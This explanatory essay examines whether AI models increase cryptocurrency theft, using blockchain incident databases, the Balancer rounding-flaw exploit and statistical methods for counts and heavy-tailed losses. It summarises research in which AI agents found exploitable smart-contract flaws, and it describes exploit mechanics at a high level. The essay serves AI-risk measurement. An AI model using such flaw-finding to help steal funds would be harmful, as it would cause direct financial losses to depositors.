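# Using Cryptocurrency Theft Records to Measure Whether AI Helps Attackers

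## What blockchain theft records contain and what AI uplift means

Blockchain theft records are public ledger entries that show when digital assets were stolen, what was taken, which accounts received it and often the exact program the thief exploited. AI safety researchers can use them to study whether AI models are making real attackers more successful. Models have become good at finding and exploiting software flaws in tests, but there is much less evidence from actual crime. Blockchain thefts are among the few crimes that leave a public record of the date, the value of the stolen assets and where they went.

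### Blockchains, smart contracts and decentralized finance

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. They follow a fixed procedure to agree on new transactions, which they add in numbered, time-stamped batches called blocks. On a public blockchain such as Ethereum, anyone can read every entry, and in practice nobody can rewrite an old one. An account appears only as an address, a long string of characters without a name. Whoever holds the secret key for that address can move the assets in it.

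Ethereum and similar blockchains also store programs. A smart contract is a program that holds assets and moves them by fixed rules, without a bank or other intermediary approving each step. Developers put it on the blockchain in a transaction called the deployment, after which any user, including an attacker, can send it instructions.

The deployed program is machine code, which is hard to read, so many developers also publish the source code. A registry checks that the source code matches the program on the blockchain. If it does, the contract is called "verified", which means that people can read its source code but doesn't show that the contract is safe. Sourcify (2024), one such registry, has an entry for a program that creates trading pools on the Balancer exchange. The entry gives the time of verification and has fields for the deployer and the deployment transaction.

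Decentralized finance, or DeFi, consists of trading, lending and similar services run by smart contracts. *The Price of Processing* (Azar, Olivas and Sinha, 2025), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes how users deposit assets directly into these contracts. The total value locked, or TVL, is the market value of everything on deposit at a given time. It roughly measures how much there is to steal, but it is a poor measure of how much thieves took. After the theft at Balancer in November 2025, AMBCrypto reported that the exchange's TVL had fallen from $443 million to $186 million. That drop was about twice what the attackers took, presumably because worried depositors withdrew much of the rest.

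Most contracts hold nothing worth taking. In a project for the AI developer Anthropic and the research programme MATS, Xiao, Killian and colleagues started from the 9,437,874 contracts deployed on the blockchain Binance Smart Chain between April and October 2025. They kept those that implemented the standard token format, had traded in September, had verified source code and had at least $1,000 available for trading. That left 2,849, or about one in 3,300.

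Thieves steal cryptocurrency in two main ways. In a code-flaw exploit, the thief uses an error in a contract's code or logic to make it pay out when it should not. In a key compromise, the thief gains control of the secret keys or signing systems that authorize transfers, and the contract then executes transfers that look legitimate. Azar and colleagues attribute the theft of over $600 million from Ronin in March 2022 to compromised keys. The two methods require quite different skills. Finding a code flaw is mostly a matter of reading programs closely, whereas stealing a key usually means deceiving an employee or breaking into a computer, so an AI model might help a lot with one and little with the other.

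### The Balancer theft as a record

On 3 November 2025, attackers took more than $120 million from Balancer, an exchange that runs on smart contracts, and from projects that had copied its code. They exploited a flaw in the code, which in certain trades rounded an amount down instead of up, so the pool received slightly too little in return.

The time of the attack is easy to establish from the ledger, although published accounts differ slightly. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security firm OpenZeppelin, put the start at about 07:40 UTC, while the timeline in Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) gives 07:45, converted from local time. Xeonus and 0xDanko's *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, a proposal to Balancer's governing body, lists the last block before the first exploit transaction on each of four blockchains.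 On Ethereum it was block 23,717,626, whose time stamp is public.

The quantities of assets taken are just as definite. According to Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*, the first transaction took 6,586 WETH, 6,851 osETH and 4,259 wstETH. All three are tokens that stand for ether, Ethereum's own currency, and together they were worth about $63 million. Dollar totals for the whole event are less certain. Barda and colleagues arrive at $128.64 million, while BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) gives "over $125 million" including the copied projects. The total depends on the prices used, the victims included and whether recovered funds are subtracted. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts reported recoveries at about $45 million. There may also have been more than one thief, since BlockSec observed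 numerous copycat transactions after the first attack. A single incident in a database (one theft or loss event, by that database's own definition) can therefore be the work of several people.

Deployment time is harder to establish. Brener and colleagues trace the flaw to changes that Balancer's developers made between July and September 2021, with a code comment that described the expected effect of the rounding as "minimal". Counted from then, the flaw survived for more than four years. But each pool is a separate contract with its own deployment date. One of the two pools that the first transaction emptied was very probably the "new" osETH/ETH pool in Stake DAO's *[BIP-496] Enable osETH/ETH Gauge [Ethereum] with 10% emission cap*, a proposal of 30 November 2023, which would make the pool about two years old when it was emptied. Balancer's own documentation can't replace the blockchain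 record for these dates, because the dates listed in its *V3 Pool Deployments* are those of the deployment task and not necessarily of the deployment itself.

Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025), time-stamped 10:12 UTC, reported a loss of about $128 million. Certora's timeline puts the identification of the cause eighteen minutes later. Such quick disclosure is fairly typical. Azar and colleagues measured the delay from the first malicious transaction to the first public announcement for 49 DeFi thefts between 2020 and 2024. The median was one hour and 51 minutes, and the longest was 230 days.

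Records of ordinary cybercrime are less complete. A company that pays a ransom to recover its files may tell no one. If it does report the attack, the loss is an estimate that mixes the ransom with repairs and lost business. Xiao and colleagues similarly argue that pricing a software flaw generally requires modeling who uses the software and what the damage and repairs would cost, and that much of this is speculation. By contrast, a flaw in a smart contract is worth roughly the market value, on the day of the theft, of the tokens a thief can steal through it.

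Still, the records lack three things that matter a great deal for measuring AI's role. The first is failed attempts. Attackers can rehearse on a private copy of the blockchain, and BlockSec found that the Balancer attacker had done some of the calculations off the ledger. Attempts that fail in private leave no public trace, so a researcher can count successful attacks without knowing how many contracts attackers tried. The second is the thief's identity. Halborn, another security firm, noted that the Balancer attacker started with 100 ether from Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many users' coins to hide their origin, and took this as a sign of earlier thefts. That suspicion is reasonable but unproven. The third is the tools behind an attack. Leftover debugging lines in the attacker's contract prompted speculation about AI help, according to CryptoNewz's *Old Bug May Have Cost Balancer DeFi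 Protocol Over $100M*, but human programmers also leave such lines behind.

### AI uplift as a comparison

AI uplift is how much more attackers achieve with AI than the same attackers would achieve without it. Written as a difference,

uplift = thefts with AI − thefts without AI,

where both terms refer to the same attackers, the same period, the same contracts and the same money at risk. Only one of the two terms is observable. Nobody can rerun 2026 without language models, so any figure for uplift rests on an estimate of what would have happened in that other world.

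Measured uplift depends heavily on the estimate of what attackers would have done without AI. Suppose a database lists 50 code-flaw exploits in one year and 60 in the next. If deposits in DeFi grew, and the same attackers would have managed 60 without AI, uplift is zero. If instead developers became more careful, so that attackers without AI would have managed only 40, uplift is 20, twice the recorded increase. The growth in deposits and the extra care are confounders, which are factors other than attackers' use of AI that affect the number of exploits.

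Discussions of AI and crime tend to conflate capability, use and effect. Capability is what a model can do when asked. Use is whether attackers employ it. Effect is the extra theft that results, and only effect is uplift in the sense above.

In October 2025, Xiao and colleagues ran AI agents (models that can operate software tools by themselves) against simulated copies of their 2,849 contracts, and the agents found a previously unknown flaw in a service for launching tokens. Four days later, a real attacker working independently used the same flaw to take about $1,000. The test showed that AI could find the flaw, but it is unknown whether the attacker used AI. Even if the attacker did, AI may have made no difference, since a competent person reading the same public code might have found the flaw that week anyway.

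### From a model's release to a recorded loss

Several things must go right for the attacker, and then two more for the researcher, before the release of a more capable model leads to another entry in a database of thefts.

1. **Access.** Attackers need the model or one about as good, and its safeguards must fail to stop them.
2. **Adoption.** They have to build it into their work. People who already steal successfully by other means may be in no hurry.
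3. **Search.** They have to point it at promising contracts among the millions that hold nothing.
4. **A working exploit.** Noticing a weakness is not enough. In Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025), the firm recalls that it reported the same rounding weakness in a related type of Balancer pool in October 2021, but marked its severity "undetermined" because it could not establish whether anyone could exploit it.
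5. **Money present.** The contract must hold funds when the exploit is ready. Another flaw that the agents of Xiao and colleagues found was worth about $2,500 in October 2025. At the contract's peak in June it would have been worth nearly $19,000.
6. **Theft.** The attacker must go through with it, and get there first. In the case of that $2,500 flaw an anonymous white hat, a researcher who finds flaws in order to report them or rescue funds, removed the assets and returned them to their owners.
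7. **Detection.** Someone has to recognize a handful of transactions, among millions of legitimate ones, as a theft.
8. **Listing.** Whoever maintains a database has to hear of the theft and decide that it qualifies. Small ones may well drop out here. The smallest theft in the sample of Azar and colleagues was $500,000, which is 500 times what the attacker took from the token-launching service.

A potential AI-assisted theft reaches the database only if it survives all eight links, so the survival rates multiply. If 80% survived each link, only about 17% would reach the database (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17), and if any link let nothing through, the count would be zero however capable the model. More capability at one link can also be wasted at the next. For example, two attackers with the same model might find the same flaw and each produce a working exploit, but the money can be stolen only once.

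A break anywhere in the chain therefore hides uplift from anyone who looks only at the final count. If attackers have not adopted the model, or white hats keep securing the funds first, AI has not yet added to thefts, and the count will not show its potential to do so until that changes. If the break comes at detection or listing, people have already lost money to AI-assisted theft even though the series looks flat. Delays also hide uplift, to a lesser extent, since a model released in spring may not show up in that summer's thefts.

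Researchers can look for uplift in three measures. The simplest is frequency, the number of successful thefts in a period, preferably relative to the number of contracts or the amount of money exposed. The second is attack type. If AI helps mainly with reading code, exploits of code flaws should grow relative to key compromises. But AI that writes convincing messages could also help attackers steal keys, so key compromises are not a clean comparison group. The third is time to exploit, the time between a contract's deployment and its first successful exploit. Xiao and colleagues expect this to shrink as scanning gets cheaper. That seems right for new contracts, but cheaper scanning also makes it worthwhile to recheck old ones, so AI could lengthen the average time to exploit by helping attackers find flaws in contracts deployed years ago.

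Theft records are much messier than tests of AI models, but they record actual harm, which is what forecasters of AI risk mostly want to know about. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test problems, measures capability. Even the one that Xiao and colleagues built from 405 contracts with real histories of exploitation scores models in simulated dollars, not actual losses. Converting those scores into expected losses requires a conversion rate, which can only be learned from real-world outcomes. If scores rise steeply for two years while recorded thefts stay level, then, unless thefts are going undetected or unlisted, something between the exploit and the loss is holding attackers back, and a forecast based on scores alone will be too high.

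Smart contracts are a sensible place to look early for AI uplift because their code is often public and a successful exploit pays at once. Xiao and colleagues suggest that open code of this sort may be the first to face large-scale automated attack. The same features make smart contracts unusual targets. An intruder in a hospital's network still has to turn access into money, usually by negotiating with people, and AI could speed up attacks on smart contracts without helping much with that step.

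## Choosing and cleaning the incident data

Nobody keeps an official register of cryptocurrency thefts. Security firms, data companies and volunteers keep their own lists, using different criteria for what to include. The lists differ on how many thefts there were, and even on whether the number rose or fell. Anyone looking for AI uplift therefore has to choose a source, clean it and estimate what it leaves out before comparing one period with another.

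### What the main databases cover

Two organizations publish tables of individual incidents that anyone can read. *Crypto Hacks* (2026), from DefiLlama, a data company that also tracks DeFi deposits, lists each incident's date, attack type, technique and, where known, loss. SlowMist, a security firm, keeps a longer list called Hacked, with a short description of each event.

The half-year totals in CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026) and TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) are less useful for research because they come without a row for each incident. CertiK is a security firm, and TRM Labs traces stolen funds. Immunefi, which runs reward programs for people who report flaws, publishes *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard*. Chainalysis, another tracing company, also counts thefts from individuals. It found 158,000 compromises of personal wallets in 2025, according to Fortune's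 *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (2025).

DeFiHackLabs is a community collection of programs that re-enact past attacks on a copy of the blockchain. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *From Transactions to Exploits* that it contains over 670 reproductions.

| Source | What it covers | Minimum loss | Scams and phishing | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefiLlama | DeFi, exchanges, wallets and related services; 1,391 incidents by 6 December 2026 | None | Some phishing through hijacked websites | Adds and recodes past incidents |
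| SlowMist | All of crypto; 2,328 events by 28 October 2026 | None apparent; lists unknown losses | Includes rug pulls, where insiders or promoters run off with investors' money | No stated policy |
| CertiK | All of crypto, including physical attacks | None apparent | Includes both | Restates past months, up and down |
| TRM Labs | Hacks and exploits across crypto | None stated | Leaves out both | Has raised a past total |
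| Immunefi | DeFi only, without exchanges | None stated | Leaves out fraud and rug pulls | No stated policy; uses DefiLlama's data |
| Chainalysis | Services and personal wallets | None stated | Includes thefts from individuals | No stated policy |
| DeFiHackLabs | Attacks that someone has reproduced | None stated | Outside its scope | Grows as people add old attacks |

DefiLlama's list extends beyond decentralized finance. Its recent entries include a mining platform whose customers lost income, and a web-testing company, Optimizely, whose hijacked scripts redirected about $2,260 of payments. In October 2026 it listed a theft of 70 cents. Such entries are a nuisance, but a researcher can filter them out, which is impossible with a source that publishes only a total. DefiLlama is therefore probably the best starting point, with SlowMist as the second list to check it against.

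### How far they disagree

CertiK counted 344 incidents in the first half of 2026, and TRM Labs counted 207. The security firm Blockaid verified 212, according to Unchained's *Crypto lost $1.1 billion across 212 exploits in H1 2026* (2026). In a newsletter (2026), DefiLlama reported just over 140 for the year by mid-July.

Differences in scope explain only part of the gap between CertiK's and TRM Labs' incident counts. CertiK includes 63 phishing incidents, which TRM Labs leaves out, but it also counts 204 code vulnerability incidents, while TRM Labs counts 125 smart contract exploits. CertiK may record more small thefts, since its median loss for the half-year was $138,703, compared with about $219,000 for TRM Labs.

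For measuring AI uplift, disagreement about how much incident counts changed is a bigger problem than disagreement about their level. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, CertiK's count went from 345 to 344, while TRM Labs' rose from 83 to 207. A fall in phishing from 132 incidents to 63 hid a rise in CertiK's other incidents from 213 to 281, but that 32% increase is still far below TRM Labs' 149%. Blockaid's 2026 count of 212 was about 3.4 times its count for all of 2025, which implies only about 62 incidents that year, fewer than TRM Labs found in the first six months. Blockaid and TRM Labs therefore nearly agree about 2026 but differ widely about 2025. One likely reason is that Blockaid got better at finding incidents.

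The trackers' counts also changed differently between 2024 and 2025. SlowMist's fell from 410 to about 200, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto hacks dropped by half in 2025*. Immunefi's rose from 94 to 97, as The Block's *Crypto hacks average $25 million as largest exploits skew industry losses* (2026) reported. The monthly figures in CertiK's *Security Dashboard* (2026) add up to 836 for 2024 and 799 for 2025.

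Agreement between sources can also mislead. The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026) attributes to Immunefi a count of 207 incidents and $972 million in losses for the half-year. TRM Labs gives exactly the same figures, so both almost certainly come from a single count.

Published figures for the median loss, the amount that half of all incidents exceed, vary even more. Immunefi's study of DeFi gives $1.5 million for 2025, while its wider dataset gives about $2.2 million for 2024 and 2025 together. CertiK's median for the first half of 2025 was about $89,000, according to The Daily Hodl (2025).

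On 6 December 2026, DefiLlama's 50 most recent entries ran from 5 November to 4 December, and nine of them had no loss figure.

| Treatment of the 50 entries | Incidents left | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Count the nine blanks as zero | 50 | $306,000 |
| Leave out the blanks | 41 | $496,000 |
| Keep losses of at least $100,000 | 29 | $968,000 |
| Keep losses of at least $1 million | 14 | $3.0 million |

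One month of one database can yield medians that differ tenfold, without anyone disputing a single theft.

### How counts change after publication

In mid-June 2026, The Defiant's *Q2 2026 Sets All-Time High for DeFi Hack Count* (2026) reported about 70 exploits for the second quarter, using DefiLlama's data. The July newsletter reported 99. Most of the increase is because the earlier count covered only about 75 of the quarter's 91 days. At the same pace, the full quarter would have had about 85 exploits. The other 14 or so came from a busy end of June, late additions to the data, or both.

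Later growth in DefiLlama's total for 2026 is harder to explain. The total rose by about 180, from just over 140 in mid-July to 320 on 29 October. Yet Immunefi, citing DefiLlama, reports only 35 incidents in September, and October was running at a similar rate. That leaves about 110 for the second half of July and August, more than twice the usual pace. Those weeks may really have been that bad, but it seems at least as likely that DefiLlama added older incidents or widened its scope, or that the newsletter used a narrower definition. We can't tell which from the two totals alone.

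CertiK has made larger changes. Its July report gave 345 incidents for the first half of 2025 and 344 for the first half of 2026, but its dashboard for November 2026 shows 427 and 409. Incidents reported late could explain both increases. But the count for the first half of 2024 fell from 408 in CertiK's *2024 Q2H1 Hack3d Report* (2024) to 383 on the dashboard, so CertiK must also have removed or reclassified some incidents. Batycka (2025) reported in *$2.1b in crypto lost to hacks and exploits* that TRM Labs had counted 75 incidents for the first half of 2025. A year later, TRM Labs gave 83 for the same period.

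These revisions range from a cut of 6% to an increase of 24%, so revision alone could account for a year-on-year change of less than about 25%. The usual remedy is to compare periods at the same age, for example by using the figures the database showed 90 days after each quarter ended. This assumes a steady reporting delay, but Global Ledger (2026) found that major hacks became public significantly faster in the first half of 2026 than in the previous reporting period. Faster disclosure makes a recent quarter appear to have more theft than an older one did at the same age.

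### Cleaning the data, step by step

The order of the steps matters, because merging and pricing depend on what counts as an incident.

1. Fix the inclusion rule before looking at any trend. For AI uplift, a workable rule admits every event in which an outsider took assets without permission from a smart contract, or from a service that holds other people's assets. That leaves out rug pulls, thefts from single individuals and attempts that took nothing. CertiK's 96 incidents for October 2026 include five "threats" with no loss, and in November DefiLlama listed an attack on Hifi Finance that was still waiting in a queue. It is better to flag such rows than to delete them, so that another researcher can try a different rule.

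2. Merge duplicates. PhishDestroy, which combines DefiLlama's records with an older archive, treats two records as the same incident if the project names match and the dates are within three days. This rule correctly keeps apart two thefts from Initia, on 23 October and 10 November 2026. It misses others. DefiLlama's "Fence Finance" of 27 October is SlowMist's "TranchePool" of 28 October. DefiLlama also has separate entries, 13 days apart, for a breach of Keplr wallets and for CALC, a project that lost its funds in that same breach. Transaction identifiers are unique, so they make a much safer key than names.

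3. Split multi-chain events. The clean table needs one row for the whole event and a sub-row for each blockchain, with the loss on that chain. Immunefi's chain rankings instead assign the full loss to every chain affected. The Balancer theft of $128 million hit six chains, so adding up those rankings would turn it into $768 million. Transactions are different again. Alhaidari, Palanisamy and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation*, collected 298 exploits that consisted of 402 transactions. For counting attacks, the whole event is the right unit.

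4. Date each event by block, using the time stamp of the first malicious transaction. DefiLlama dates a theft from Pennysia to 13 November 2026, although its own description gives 12 November. Predict.fun lost money in two waves, on 22 and 27 October, and both DefiLlama and SlowMist list it under the later date. A few days hardly affect a quarterly count, but they can put a theft on the wrong side of an AI model's release.

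5. Price the assets at the time of the theft, and record the thief's proceeds separately. Thinly traded tokens are rarely worth their quoted price to a thief. An attacker took tokens worth $496,000 from users of LUKSO and exchanged them for about $95,000 in ether. Early estimates also go wrong. White, in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*, notes that researchers first put that loss at about $4.9 million.

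6. Record recoveries in their own column. The theft from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 came to $6.36 billion, of which Binance's partners later froze about $3 billion. CertiK subtracts frozen and returned funds from its monthly figures, which leaves $3.72 billion for all of October. To measure attackers' success the gross figure is better, since a freeze comes after the theft and depends on other people's reactions.

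7. Code the attack type without knowing the date. Someone who expects AI to have increased code-flaw exploits may, in doubtful cases, see more of them in 2026. Removing dates and mentions of AI from the descriptions prevents this, and having two people code separately shows how often the categories are unclear. The databases' own codes are not good enough. DefiLlama put a $40 million breach of the exchange Mercado Bitcoin under "Protocol Logic" with the technique "Unknown", so that label seems to be partly a place for unexplained cases. CertiK's "Exploit" category for October must include Binance, where the suspected way in was an engineer's laptop. And in the Predict.fun case SlowMist has a leaked key where DefiLlama has a compromised website.

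8. Freeze a copy. Every calculation should use the same saved table, with its date, because the live one keeps changing. On 22 November 2026 DefiLlama had the theft from CyberConnect as a forged message between blockchains. Two weeks later it was a key compromise. Comparing saved copies also measures reporting delay. DefiLlama's total for 2026 grew by 63 between 29 October and 6 December, and about 60 of those incidents dated from 29 October or later, so it added few old ones in that period.

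### What the lists leave out

A list that always misses the same share of thefts still gives the right growth rate. Trouble starts when the share changes:

recorded growth = true growth × (later coverage ÷ earlier coverage).

Here, growth is the later count divided by the earlier one, and coverage is the share of thefts that the list includes. If coverage improved from 50% to 65% while the number of thefts stayed the same, the count would still rise by 30%.

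The most obvious gap in the incident data is small thefts. For June 2026, Halborn's *Month in Review* (2026) counts 11 DeFi hacks with losses of at least $1 million. PeckShield counted 40 "major" incidents, according to The Block's *Crypto hack theft falls 7% in June to $76 million* (2026), and CertiK's dashboard lists 78. Academic datasets can be even more selective. Beyer's *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) uses 218 incidents from more than four years, with an average loss of about $36 million. A dataset like this is reasonable for studying very large thefts but poor for detecting AI uplift. If AI makes attacks cheaper, the effect may first appear in thefts of a few thousand dollars that were previously not worth a skilled person's time, and a high loss threshold excludes those thefts.

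DefiLlama also omits some large losses. SlowMist recorded a theft of $821,920 through a flaw in the NEM token contract on 22 October 2026, and DefiLlama still did not list it on 17 November. The largest loss PeckShield recorded that November was about $133 million from the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, according to CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026), and DefiLlama has no entry for it. Other incidents are listed without an amount, such as the nine in DefiLlama's list above.

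White-hat rescues need their own category. They show that a flaw was exploitable even though no criminal profited, so counting them as thefts overstates harm, while dropping them understates how many flaws people are finding. After the Keplr breach, the companies involved used the same vulnerability to move about $5.6 million out of exposed wallets before attackers could take it. In another case, an automated trading program got ahead of an attacker and took $7.45 million, and its operator then claimed to be a white hat and asked for a reward.

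Most failed attempts leave no trace, but a few become known when a defense stops part of an attack. The thief who took $2.23 million from Arcus Perps requested another $3 million, which a withdrawal limit blocked. Loopscale, a lending service, received more than 30,000 malicious requests a day and said that depositors lost nothing. Cases like these are worth keeping in a separate table, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate because victims disclose only some of the failures they notice.

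Datasets built from reproductions also leave out many incidents. Su and colleagues found in January 2026 that about half of real incidents had no public reproduction. The missing half is unlikely to be random, since writing a reproduction takes expert labor and people presumably prefer attacks that are famous or easy to follow. Results from the reproduced half may not hold for the rest.

AI also makes these collections grow faster. Su and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to write reproductions of attacks from their transactions, at about seven cents each. In two days they contributed 33 new reproductions, 38% of all submissions that month. A researcher who counts reproductions over time could easily mistake an increase caused by researchers using AI to write them for evidence that AI is helping attackers.

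### Estimating how many incidents are missing

Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals, gives a rough idea of how many incidents no list contains. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and releases them, then catches a second batch. If half of the second batch carry marks, the first batch was probably about half of the fish in the lake. With two databases, the estimated number of incidents is

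N = n₁ × n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of incidents in each database and m is the number that appear in both.

Suppose one database lists 140 incidents and another lists 207, with 110 in both (these figures are invented). The first database contains 53% of the incidents in the second. If it also contains 53% of all incidents, the total is about 263 (140 × 207 / 110). The two databases together list 237 incidents (140 + 207 − 110), so about 26 are missing from both. Chance alone makes that estimate uncertain by roughly 15 either way.

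Matching errors can affect the estimate more than chance does. If 15 of the 110 shared incidents went unmatched because they were listed under different names, m would be 95 and the estimate would rise to 305.

The method also assumes that the databases find incidents independently, and this assumption is usually the one that fails. Suppose the keepers of the larger database copy 20 of the 30 incidents they had missed from the smaller one. Their list grows to 227 and the overlap to 130, so the estimate drops to about 245, although the number of thefts hasn't changed. If they copy all 30, the estimate is 237, which is the number already listed, so no thefts appear to be missing. Copying makes N too low because the formula counts the extra overlap as evidence of thorough coverage. Comparing Immunefi's DeFi data with DefiLlama's would therefore be pointless, because one comes from the other.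 Publicity can also make N too low without any copying, because famous thefts get into every list while obscure ones get into none.

A real week shows how much N depends on the cleaning. For 22 to 28 October 2026, SlowMist and DefiLlama each listed 11 incidents, and seven were on both lists, so N is 11 × 11 / 7, or about 17. But SlowMist's list includes a token that promoters pumped up and sold, and DefiLlama's includes the unexecuted attack on Hifi Finance and another incident with a loss of zero. Removing those three leaves 10 and nine, and N falls to about 13, one more than the 12 distinct incidents on the two lists. If Fence Finance and TranchePool were not matched as the same incident, N would be 15. One week is far too little data for a serious estimate. Both firms also probably follow many of the same alerts on social media, so 13 is better read as a minimum.

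Adding a third list compiled in a different way would help, for example from an automated search of the blockchain for transactions that look like attacks. Applying the method separately to small and large thefts would reduce the effect of publicity. Neither step can account for thefts that had no chance of getting onto any list, such as those from abandoned contracts whose owners never noticed.

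## Measuring how often attacks succeed and how much they take

With a cleaned list, a researcher can count the successful thefts in a period and add up the losses, but can't calculate a true success rate because the number of failed attempts is unknown. In 2026 the number of thefts and the total losses often diverged. The Block reported that incidents reached a record in the first half of the year, while losses were less than half those of the first half of 2025. By the end of November, losses for the year were more than three times the previous year's, mainly because of one theft from Binance.

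### Incidents and losses from 2021 to 2026

DeFi losses peaked at $2.62 billion in 2022. Immunefi puts them at $534 million in 2024 and $680 million in 2025, and attributes the 2025 increase to a handful of large thefts. The number of incidents didn't fall with the losses. Crowdfund Insider's *Immunefi Study Finds Largest Hacks Increase in Value* (2026) reports that Immunefi counted 71 incidents across all of crypto in 2021, 66 in 2022, 97 in 2023, 94 in 2024 and 97 in 2025.

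The count then jumped in the second quarter of 2026, when DefiLlama recorded 99 incidents, more than in any earlier quarter. Immunefi, which works from DefiLlama's data, counted 377 incidents from January to November 2026, up from 134 in the same months of 2025. That fits DefiLlama's running total for the year, which was 372 on 28 November and 383 on 6 December.

Most of the rise seems to have come since April. DefiLlama had just over 140 incidents for the year by mid-July, and subtracting the second quarter's 99 leaves about 40 for the first quarter and early July combined. The first quarter was therefore close to the 2025 average of about 37 incidents a quarter, though DefiLlama may have added older incidents to it since mid-July.

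Joining this series to older ones is risky. Immunefi's *Crypto Losses November 2024 Report* (2024) counted 209 incidents in the first eleven months of 2024, more than twice the 94 that Immunefi later gave for the whole year. The older count included rug pulls. Comparing 209 with 377 would suggest that incidents rose by 80% in two years, but part of that difference comes from the change in definition.

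### How certain the increase is

The two eleven-month periods are equally long, so the ratio of the rates is 377/134 = 2.81. How far could chance have moved that number? If thefts happen independently and at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The 95% interval for the ratio is then

2.81 × exp(±1.96 × √(1/377 + 1/134)),

or about 2.3 to 3.4.

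Thefts are not independent, though. One flaw can expose many projects because developers copy each other's code, as happened with the projects that had copied Balancer. Projects also share suppliers and settings. Attackers took $292 million from KelpDAO in April 2026 through a bridge that relied on a single verifier, and Immunefi notes that 47% of the applications on the same messaging system had the same minimal setup at the time. Thieves also watch each other. White, in *K3 Capital's yield-bearing sBOLD vault drained in flash loan attack*, describes copycats joining in after the first theft and helping to empty a $3.43 million vault within minutes. Good data cleaning merges thefts from the same vault into one incident, but it can't merge attacks on separate projects that share a weakness.

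Clustering makes counts vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution. If attacks always came in independent groups of three, the variance would be three times the Poisson value, and the 134 incidents of 2025 would carry only as much information as about 45 independent ones. The standard error would grow by a factor of √3, which would widen the interval to about 2.0 to 4.0.

Three is a reasonable guess for the ratio of variance to mean. Immunefi's five annual counts for 2021 to 2025 have a mean of 85 and a variance of about 232, a ratio of 2.7. Five counts are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, and some of the variation is probably real change in the underlying rate. But the exact ratio hardly matters here, because the variance would have to be about 27 times the Poisson value before the interval included 1 (no change).

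So chance is not a serious explanation for the increase. Better coverage is more plausible, since neither interval allows for it. DefiLlama now lists many small thefts, such as one of $20,000 from a project called FH Token, and it may have missed similar ones in 2025. If DefiLlama would have missed half of the 2026 incidents a year earlier, the ratio would drop to 1.4. To explain the whole increase, coverage would need to have risen 2.8-fold, for example from 30% of thefts to 84%. That seems too large a rise for a well-established list, but a researcher could check by searching the blockchain for unlisted thefts from 2025.

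Comparisons between neighboring quarters are much weaker. EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026) gives 222 incidents for the second quarter of 2026 and 268 for the third, a ratio of 1.21. If incidents are independent, the interval for that ratio is about 1.01 to 1.44. If the variance is tripled, the interval is 0.89 to 1.64, so the underlying rate of attacks may not have risen.

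### Why dollar totals mislead

Losses from January to November were $8.84 billion in 2026 and $2.69 billion in 2025. The Binance theft accounts for $6.36 billion of the 2026 losses, and the February 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit accounts for about $1.5 billion of the 2025 losses.

| Measure, January to November | 2025 | 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 134 | 377 | 2.8 |
| Total loss | $2.69 billion | $8.84 billion | 3.3 |
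| Total without the largest theft | $1.19 billion | $2.48 billion | 2.1 |
| Mean loss | $20.1 million | $23.4 million | 1.2 |
| Mean without the largest theft | $8.9 million | $6.6 million | 0.7 |
| Median loss | $811,000 | $400,000 | 0.5 |

Removing a single theft from each year turns a rise in the mean into a fall. Losses can be even more concentrated within a single month. EconoTimes' *Binance Incident Accounts for 97.4% of October Web3 Loss Estimate* (2026) reports a count of 45 incidents for October 2026, in which the Binance incident made up 97.4% of the estimated losses.

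Theft losses are "heavy-tailed", meaning that a few very large thefts account for most of the total. For the 191 thefts that Immunefi counted in 2024 and 2025, Coinlive reports an average loss of about $24.5 million, eleven times the median of $2.2 million. The five largest thefts made up 62% of the money stolen, and the ten largest made up 73%.

A common model for such data is the Pareto distribution, in which the share of thefts larger than x is proportional to x^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, so the sample average does not converge as more thefts are added.

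PeckShield's list of the ten largest thefts of 2026 up to 31 October gives a rough estimate of α. InternetUA's *Збитки від хакерських атак у жовтні сягнули $6,48 млрд* (2026) lists the losses, in millions of dollars, as 6,300, 387.5, 320, 292, 285, 130, 93, 74, 31 and 28.9. The Hill estimator, a standard method, divides each of the other nine losses by the smallest and averages the natural logarithms of the results. The average is 2.07, and α is its inverse, about 0.48. Without the largest theft, from Binance, α is about 0.60. Ten thefts are too few to estimate α precisely, and real losses can't exceed the money that exists. But both estimates are well below 1, so a year's average loss is nearly useless for forecasting the next year's.

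Such a low α also means that the total amount stolen grows faster than the number of thefts. In a Pareto distribution, the typical size of the largest loss grows in proportion to n^(1/α), where n is the number of thefts. With α at 0.48, 2.8 times as many thefts would typically make the largest loss, and roughly the total as well, eight or nine times as large, even if attackers were no better at stealing large sums. A record theft in a year with many thefts is therefore weak evidence that attackers have become more capable.

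Researchers can limit the influence of the largest thefts in several ways. The median does not depend on how big those thefts are. A count of thefts above a fixed threshold, such as $1 million, gives a $2 million theft and a $2 billion theft equal weight, and it depends less on whether a database lists tiny incidents. A trimmed total leaves out the largest few thefts and adds up the rest.

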